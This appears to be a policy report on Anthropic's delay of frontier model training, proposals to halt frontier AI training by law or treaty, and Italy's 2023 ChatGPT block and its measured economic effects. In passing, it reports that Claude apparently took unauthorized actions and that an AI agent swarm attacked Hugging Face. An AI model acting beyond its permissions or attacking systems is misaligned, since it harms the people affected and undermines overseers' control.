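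The company also made a rule about the feedback loop. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Many of them had worked on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the transfers take people away from making models more capable. The company built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using a major new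 algorithm in training, it now also assesses whether the algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

Before these measures, starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to product work, according to Fortune and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

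### What carried on

Customers noticed little of the delay, which did not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Research also continued. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October, all better than anything the public could use. The delay does not stop staff from using these models for research or improving them through post-training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one cycle of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, a possibility outsiders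 cannot rule out.

Even if Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks and otherwise progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, its average over a year would still have been about 1.7 times the old rate (1.9 × 46 ÷ 52).

For now, the 14-day wait probably slows research even less. Suppose a new model arrives every eight weeks and makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did. If researchers could use it immediately, they would get as much done in those eight weeks as in 9.6 weeks with the older model. Waiting two weeks reduces that to 9.2 weeks' worth (2 + 6 × 1.2), a loss of about 4%. The rule would matter more if the loop sped up. If new models came every three weeks, researchers would spend two of those three weeks working with the older one. The rule is therefore better suited to guarding against a runaway loop than to slowing current progress.

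### A weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary rules, used to commit the company to halting work on new models if they outpaced its safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, weakened that commitment, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

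Vague promises were already common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like a pause. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards. Anthropic's new condition carries the same danger, because a company is least likely to have a clear lead when the race is closest, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners.

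Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October, raises further doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will pace development only if the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. The delay, however, shows that the company will slow down a little on its own, since nobody else had to agree to it.

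### Why slow down but not stop

Amodei opposes a full stop because he worries about authoritarian states and lost benefits, and because he believes careful developers can build powerful AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also has a theory of how one company's restraint spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then often take more interest in the practice. He says this works best for a company in the lead, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

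RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues against Anthropic stopping alone. If the chance that AI turns out well is 80% when Anthropic wins the race and 60% when a less careful rival does, Anthropic makes things worse by dropping out. The figures are only illustrative, and the argument rests on the assumption that Anthropic's presence doesn't lower everyone's chances by speeding up the race. It also doesn't apply to a stop that includes every company.

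Mowshowitz attacks both weak points, arguing that by racing to be at the top, Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence too, and that its standards are still "woefully inadequate". He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined, and to explain why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely. These are the right questions, because if Amodei would refuse even a universal pause, then China is not his decisive reason for refusing, and much depends on his claim that Anthropic can build these systems safely, which he has asserted more than argued.

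Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspects commercial interest. He grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but observes that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead of its rivals, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also expects evaluators who work inside a company to be captured by it, as Enron's auditors were, unless a government backs them. METR's report is mixed evidence on this. It published a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's August report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence anyone else could see.

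Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic then listed its shares on 19 November and presented the same delay as safety leadership 11 days later. The post accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and no outsider is known to check the 14-day rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about the summer's pauses when he told Fortune that pacing should be "predictable" and "verifiable".

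The same blogger thinks the fear is premature, and recalls that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full in 2019, when Amodei led research there. For much of the year in which METR found a doubling, new Claude models seemed to the blogger, a customer, to get worse at following instructions. Both can be true because benchmarks have clear answers, unlike a customer's messy code. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change twice as fast, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is often as easy to check as on a benchmark.

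Rivals did not wait for Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had stopped some of its own work that autumn because of safety problems, not to match Anthropic. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic could not extend its delay many times before losing its lead, which its policy now requires for a pause.

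## Proposals to halt frontier training by law or treaty

Because a delay like Anthropic's binds no other company, several groups have proposed that governments stop the training of more powerful models, by law in one country or by treaty between several. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one of the most concrete plans, a halt of about ten years enforced through the chips that AI runs on. Such plans mostly bear on premise 4 of the case for a pause, that a stop would hold and would have smaller downsides than milder measures.

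### Chips that can run a model but not train one

Training requires operations that inference does not. The chip must work backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed, then store the changed weights. An inference-only chip restricts these operations. Holliday told Nautilus that even a large number of such chips would be of no practical use for training a new model. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only models that have passed a safety standard.

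The most restrictive chip design builds one model's weights into the circuits. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites an early example from Taalas, which wired a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 into a chip and reported speeds of up to 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. These chips have limited appeal today because better models soon make them obsolete. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist point out that a halt to training would remove this drawback.

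Users would keep their existing chatbots and agents, and companies could keep selling them. When AI shares fell in September after calls for a slowdown, a SemiAnalysis analyst said a pause would not slow the companies' growth much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). That is plausible for a pause of several months. Over ten years, customers would miss several generations of better models, and the few companies with approved models could charge what they liked unless governments regulated their prices. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge this risk of monopoly.

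AI systems could still become more capable with these chips, because developers could let a model reason for longer or improve the software around it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A halt to training also would not make existing agents safe, because the swarm that attacked Hugging Face needed only inference. Chips that run only approved models could help prevent such attacks, provided the safety standard would have excluded the model used in that one.

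### Old chips and secret training

Under the Berkeley plan, governments would first find and register nearly all of the world's huge stock of chips that can train models. Fithian expects this to be feasible because the chips are expensive and leave sales and tax records. Inspectors would then check that nobody was using the chips for training, and owners would retire them as inference-only chips became available. Some could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared and transparent research.

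Governments would also have to stop the production of new training chips. The supply chain makes this easier because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. China has tried to build its own supply chain but still needs foreign components. The plan nonetheless assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other is doing so. If either refused, Fithian thinks other countries could slow that country down a lot but would find it much harder to stop it.

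Anyone evading a halt to train a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince inspectors that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

Several kinds of check could expose this. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. They designed their methods for US export controls, to be ready in about a year, but think the methods could also help monitor a treaty. Fithian concedes that tools for verifying what chips are doing are still immature. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments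 need not wait for better tools, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the AI companies with read-only access to messages and work logs. These inspectors would probably catch a large project at a known company, but they would do little about a secret laboratory. Each government would also have to let a rival's inspectors see valuable secrets.

When Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak replied that enforcement would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Hodak's warning seems exaggerated for the first few years, when inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and ignore laptops. It becomes more serious as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. Suppose the number needed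 to train a model like Astra halves every year. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 after five years and fewer than 100 after ten. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary office buildings. If the number halved only every three years, the same run would still take about 10,000 chips after ten years. The Berkeley researchers accept that cheating could become easier to hide, and say that how long a halt could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

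The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* discusses a different objection, that nobody can verify frontier capability. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capability. A treaty that counts chips largely avoids it, because an inspector can see whether a building is full of training hardware without knowing how capable a model is.

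### The ban bill and the 2025 Statement

The chip plan restricts training above today's frontier, while other proposals restrict a kind of AI that does not yet exist. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This condition for lifting the ban is clearer than anything in the institute's 2023 letter, but the signatories did not say how to recognise superintelligence in advance or who would enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal published a month later, set out to fill in such details. It is mainly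 a response to the fear that AI systems will permanently take power from people.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause has no set end date, so it would continue indefinitely if Congress never agreed on the regulations.

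The definition needs more detail to work as law, because some systems already outdo people at particular tasks. A chess program surpasses every human at chess, and Astra uses fewer moves than a typical player in most levels of ARC-AGI-3. If the ban covers only systems that outdo people at nearly everything, a developer may not know that it has built one until training is over. Most of the practical effect would therefore come from the temporary pause. That pause requires a definition of "advanced", however, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Common Dreams does not mention penalties. They would have to be severe, since a company worth a trillion dollars could treat an ordinary fine as a business expense.

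Congress could enforce a national pause without waiting for new chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers until there are rules for resuming training. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued against the alternative of judging each model separately. They said nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might continue just as dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If regulators cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones, that is a good reason to stop, but it also makes it hard to say when training could restart.

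President Trump opposes a slowdown and has two years left in office, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to pass the bill over his veto.

### Why two countries might race anyway

The usual objection to a halt is that the first country to stop would put itself at too great a disadvantage. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank, wrote that banning superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this objection is true. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

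In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause for safety, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1. Suppose that the countries are equally capable and that a safe defeat is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, with the model's uncertainty setting at 0.1, its chance rises to 82%. But a racer's victory has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe for both. If the catastrophe costs 1, as much as a safe win is worth, the formula gives these payoffs, with country A's first:

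| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

The 0.57, for example, is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1). This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused.

If the harm from catastrophe is raised to 4, pausing together is still worth 0.50, but racing against a rival that has paused is worth 0.20, so neither country any longer gains by breaking a joint pause. If B races, however, A gets −0.31 by pausing and −0.18 by racing, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

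### When a pause is in each country's interest

A country prefers to join a rival's pause when the cost of catastrophe, *C*, is high enough:

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ *r*) × (1 − *e*^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *r* is the chance that a racer's victory ends in catastrophe, *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *q* is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. With the values used above (*W* = 1, *r* = 0.15, *σ* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5), *C* must be at least about 1.6. *C* must be at least about 8.9 to make a country pause even while its rival races.

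Countries are more willing to pause when winning is less decisive. If *W* falls to 0.7, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has almost the same effect, since a country that is unsure how to win has less reason to take risks. A large lead affects the two countries differently. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it will join a pause however bad a catastrophe would be, but the laggard will join only if *C* is at least about 3.6. For some values of *C* below that, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls "Subversion".

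Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone would put *C* far above any of these thresholds, but governments' beliefs are what count. Roussel and colleagues admit that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, such as the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In September 2026, after a much more alarming summer, the US and Chinese governments both still rejected a slowdown.

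The model also makes pausing look safer than it is because, in it, a paused country has no chance of causing a catastrophe, however short the pause, and neither country can race while pretending to pause.

### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that a country can respond to secret cheating by resuming its own development, but only if it detects the breach early enough. As long as total computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheating country could reach the frozen frontier faster each year, leaving the other less time to catch it. Monitoring would have to improve and would eventually cost more than either country gains from cooperating.

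In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when that time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research at the original monitoring cost, the agreement lasts up to 25.5 months.

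The figures are illustrative, but they count against any long pause that does not limit chip production. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China pause together. According to Gan, they would reach an agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 and restart in 2040. The Berkeley plan is better suited to a long halt because it addresses the cause of the problem in Gan's model. If the stock of training chips shrank, a cheater would need longer to catch up, though more efficient training methods would offset some of that delay.

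The essay *AI breakout time* bases a similar idea on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build what the agreement forbids after deciding to break it, and the treaty's limits should keep that time long enough for others to respond. The Iran deal collapsed, but the essay attributes this to political pressures rather than the design. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it is less reassuring for a ten-year halt, which would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

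### What Beijing suspects

China's government has dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI came days after the company reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

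Beijing's suspicion is understandable, because a halt at today's frontier would preserve an American lead, and Amodei has written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. ChinaTalk's argument that the United States can slow down without losing its lead may reassure Washington, but it can only confirm Beijing's fears. China would gain something from a halt, because the American lead could not grow and Chinese inspectors could see what American companies were doing. It would probably still want more in return, such as easier access to inference chips.

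The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit training. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". IFP, an American think-tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. This seems a sensible first step, since the work would be useful for any agreement, from a test standard to a full halt.

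Amodei would start with narrower agreements, as the Associated Press described in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. If the easier agreements succeeded, each side would have some experience of the other being honest, which the "Trust" game requires. But AI may advance faster than the diplomacy.

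### How a halt would end

A country is more likely to sign a treaty if it knows how the treaty could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer. None specified what achievement would end the whole treaty. They mostly covered what happens if one country wants to leave early.

Finke assumes a treaty, signed by China and the members of NATO, that caps the computing power used to train a model. The treaty is meant to reduce the risks of AI development, which could include human extinction, engineered pandemics, failures of military deterrence and mass unemployment. The cap rises when a stated condition is met, and a series of increases could gradually end the restrictions. Above all, a good condition should track the real level of danger, even when companies with money at stake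 try to satisfy it only on paper. It should also leave each country free to change its mind, be easy to verify and, ideally, have worked in earlier treaties.

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to verify but has no connection to safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Scientific consensus, the condition in the 2025 Statement, is more closely tied to safety but harder to verify. Somebody has to choose the scientists and the exact question, and governments may weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the experts.

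Finke's compromise is a halt for a fixed period. Members set up a new organisation at the start, and when the period ends it specifies the conditions under which development can safely resume. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. The proposal reduces the risk that a temporary halt becomes permanent by accident, but it leaves the hardest decision, what counts as safe, to an organisation that has not been set up yet.

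### When a halt is worth its cost

A break-even rule helps to show where people disagree. A halt pays when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B* + *q* × *L*

This time, *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the halt, *p*₁ is the chance if everyone complies, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, *B* is the value of the benefits delayed, and *q* is the extra chance of catastrophe from those who evade the halt. A fair test of premise 4 should set *p*₀ to the chance under the best milder policy, such as conditional licensing, rather than under no rules.

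Whether a halt is worthwhile can depend on how much risk evaders add, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 200 years of the benefits that new frontier models would bring. A ten-year halt delays those benefits, a loss of 10 years. It also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, a gain of 0.07 × 200 = 14 years. If evaders add one percentage point of risk, that is a further loss of 2 years, and the halt is worthwhile because it gains 14 years and loses 12. If they add three points, the further loss is 6 years, and the halt does more harm than good because it loses 16.

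If a catastrophe destroys 2,000 years of benefits instead of 200, the halt's advantages outweigh its drawbacks by 140 to 70, even with three points of added risk. For anyone who expects extinction, the lost benefits hardly matter compared with whether the halt reduces the risk by more than evaders add to it. The reduction also depends on premise 3, because ten years in which nobody makes AI safer would only postpone the danger.

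The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives more weight to the harm of delay in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people alive today, nearly all of whom will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. In many of his scenarios the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which is almost the opposite of a ten-year halt starting now. His conclusion depends heavily on counting only existing people, because including future generations makes extinction much worse but a ten-year delay only a little worse.

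Medical benefits matter even to people who reject Bostrom's approach. About 60 million people die each year. If new frontier models could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to roughly 6 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 8 million lives on average. On these assumptions, even that tiny reduction in risk would roughly offset the deaths caused by delay, and a larger reduction would easily outweigh them.

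A halt could still allow some medical AI. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. He also says that the leading companies other than Google have very few people working on health, in some cases one or none. This weakens the claim that their next general model is urgently needed for cures, though a scientist could use such a model without the company's help. Under the Berkeley plan, researchers would still need training chips to build new narrow models, so their work would depend heavily on how generously governments ran the scientific preserves.

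### What polls have asked

Holliday thinks that political will may be the hardest part of the plan. Polls suggest that many Americans are worried, but the questions have differed too much to establish support for a long halt. Roussel and colleagues cite four results:

| Poll | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing humanity's extinction |
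| Support for the 2023 letter | About 60% supported the call for a six-month pause |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 64% of Americans believed superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't corroborate the 64% figure, although Roussel and colleagues say it does. A person can believe that AI is risky and still want companies to develop it. The 64% result is the closest to support for a ban, but it comes from an organisation that campaigns for one, and few people would object to something being "demonstrably safe". None of the poll questions mentions giving up new medicines or stopping while China continues.

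Hendrycks thinks that the November midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly. He may be right about the mood, but voters were not deciding on a single policy. Finke finds it plausible that the public in the United States and Britain supports limits, but notes that data from most other countries are sparse.

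## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, about a week after the date of the open letter, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users in response and reopened it on 28 April. Unlike the bans and treaties in the previous section, the order did not restrict training, so it tests the milder measures in premise 4. The closure also gave economists a rare chance to measure what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot.

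### The order and its grounds

The authority, usually called the Garante, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the EU AI Act was still a draft.

La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) reported the main grounds for the block. OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, and the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it to train models. ChatGPT had also had a data breach on 20 March. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists two more grounds. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13.

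The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, objected on a mailing list that the order did not explain the urgency. His objection is fair, because OpenAI had already fixed the fault behind the breach, and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and OpenAI itself, not the Garante, blocked Italian users. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

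### What OpenAI changed

Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, said he hoped people could use ChatGPT again soon, since many young people and companies relied on it for work. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. According to its press release, *ChatGPT*, the Garante gave the company until 30 April to deal with the information it provided, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for using their data.

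OpenAI reopened the service two days before the deadline. In four weeks, the Garante had won two changes: an age check meant to keep out children under 13, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

The Garante had also told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, and later accused the company of never doing so. If the accusation is right, OpenAI met the conditions for reopening ChatGPT but neglected one that fell due after the Garante had lifted the block, its best means of pressure.

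### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to the regulator, had begun training without first showing a legal basis for it, had not informed people adequately, had no age check and had not run the 2023 campaign.

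OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante was the wrong authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised this as its main European office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante sent Ireland the files on ongoing violations but kept the files on those it considered finished. The court said the whole case should have moved, because European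 guidance allows a case to be transferred until an authority has made its final decision. It added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to judge the details of a violation before knowing which authority had the power to rule on it.

The judgment does not clear OpenAI. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, stress that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to Italy's highest court.

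The annulment did not cover the 2023 block. The court noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to take provisional measures in an emergency, even if the lead authority is in another country. So the Garante could probably block a chatbot again, but it would find it harder to punish the company afterwards.

### Why economists treat the block as an experiment

To measure ChatGPT's effect on an economy, a researcher would ideally take it away from a random group of firms, but firms would not agree to this. The Garante did something close to it by accident. It blocked ChatGPT without warning, only in Italy, for reasons unrelated to productivity, and after many people had started using it. Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment, because it divides people into groups without regard to the outcome being studied.

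The usual way to analyse one is a "difference in differences":

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison countries after − comparison countries before)

Suppose the share of programmers who publish code on a given day stays at 20% in Italy but rises from 20% to 22% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the block is −2 percentage points, although nothing changed in Italy. The method assumes that without the block, Italy would have changed as much as the comparison countries did. Nobody can observe that, so a good study includes checks for other reasons Italy might have differed in those weeks.

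### Programmers

Within three weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days after it began. They tracked 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

The 50% figure refers to "releases", or finished versions of programs, which are fairly rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The estimated effect was a drop of 1.2 percentage points, or half, with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly among these users, and no measure did among users without an organisation. The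 effect on releases was gone by the third business day.

A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Users became less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request), but less experienced users were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and projects accepted more of their code.

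One possible explanation is that ChatGPT was misleading beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people missed the errors 39% of the time. They admit that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes the result as a sign that such tools may hinder junior developers.

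Eight days of data is thin support for these findings. The study counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as "less experienced", which would include a veteran with a new account. The days after the block were also the run-up to Easter. The two economists checked for this by repeating the analysis as if the block had happened a week earlier, and then as if it had happened before Easter in 2022, and found no similar pattern either time. But the results depend on how they adjust for trends that already differed between Italy and its neighbours. Without that adjustment, overall output rises by a statistically significant 5% and the overall fall in closed issues almost disappears. The gain among less experienced users appears with or without the adjustment, so it is the more robust finding.

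*Beyond Code* (2025) reports a third, different result: an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the block. Together, the three studies rule out a large, lasting collapse but little else. They measure only the loss of ChatGPT, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout.

### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had followed similar trends. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point index of search interest, and over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. These are index points, not percentages of all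 searches, and people who searched for VPNs did not necessarily install one.

Better evidence of actual use comes from Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was just under 10% above the expected level that week. The number using ordinary Tor connections barely changed. Tor has few users compared with ChatGPT, so this confirms that some people evaded the block but doesn't show how many.

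Evasion makes the effects of a block look smaller than they are. If a share *s* of users get round it at no cost, then

measured effect = (1 − *s*) × effect on those who lost access

*Beyond Code* found an 8.7% fall. If *s* were 30%, a figure made up for illustration, the fall among people who lost access would be 8.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 12.4%. But getting round a block takes time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky first suspected that this explained the brief drop in releases. If so, some of the measured loss came from time spent getting round the block and would have faded even if the block had continued.

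The Garante's order targeted OpenAI and did not restrict the ways people could get around the block. China went further in February 2023, when authorities told social media platforms to remove workarounds for reaching ChatGPT and tightened controls on VPNs. A democracy could do the same only by restricting tools that companies and citizens use for many legitimate purposes. Many employers already prohibit VPNs on their networks, so even a block that VPNs can bypass probably affects use at work more than use at home.

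### Share prices and financial analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined how share prices responded to the block. It matched 228 Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU or in Britain, then compared firms in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT (information and professional services) with less exposed firms. Over the four weeks of the block, shares in exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than expected from the matched firms' performance. Shares in smaller and younger firms also underperformed, but the Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

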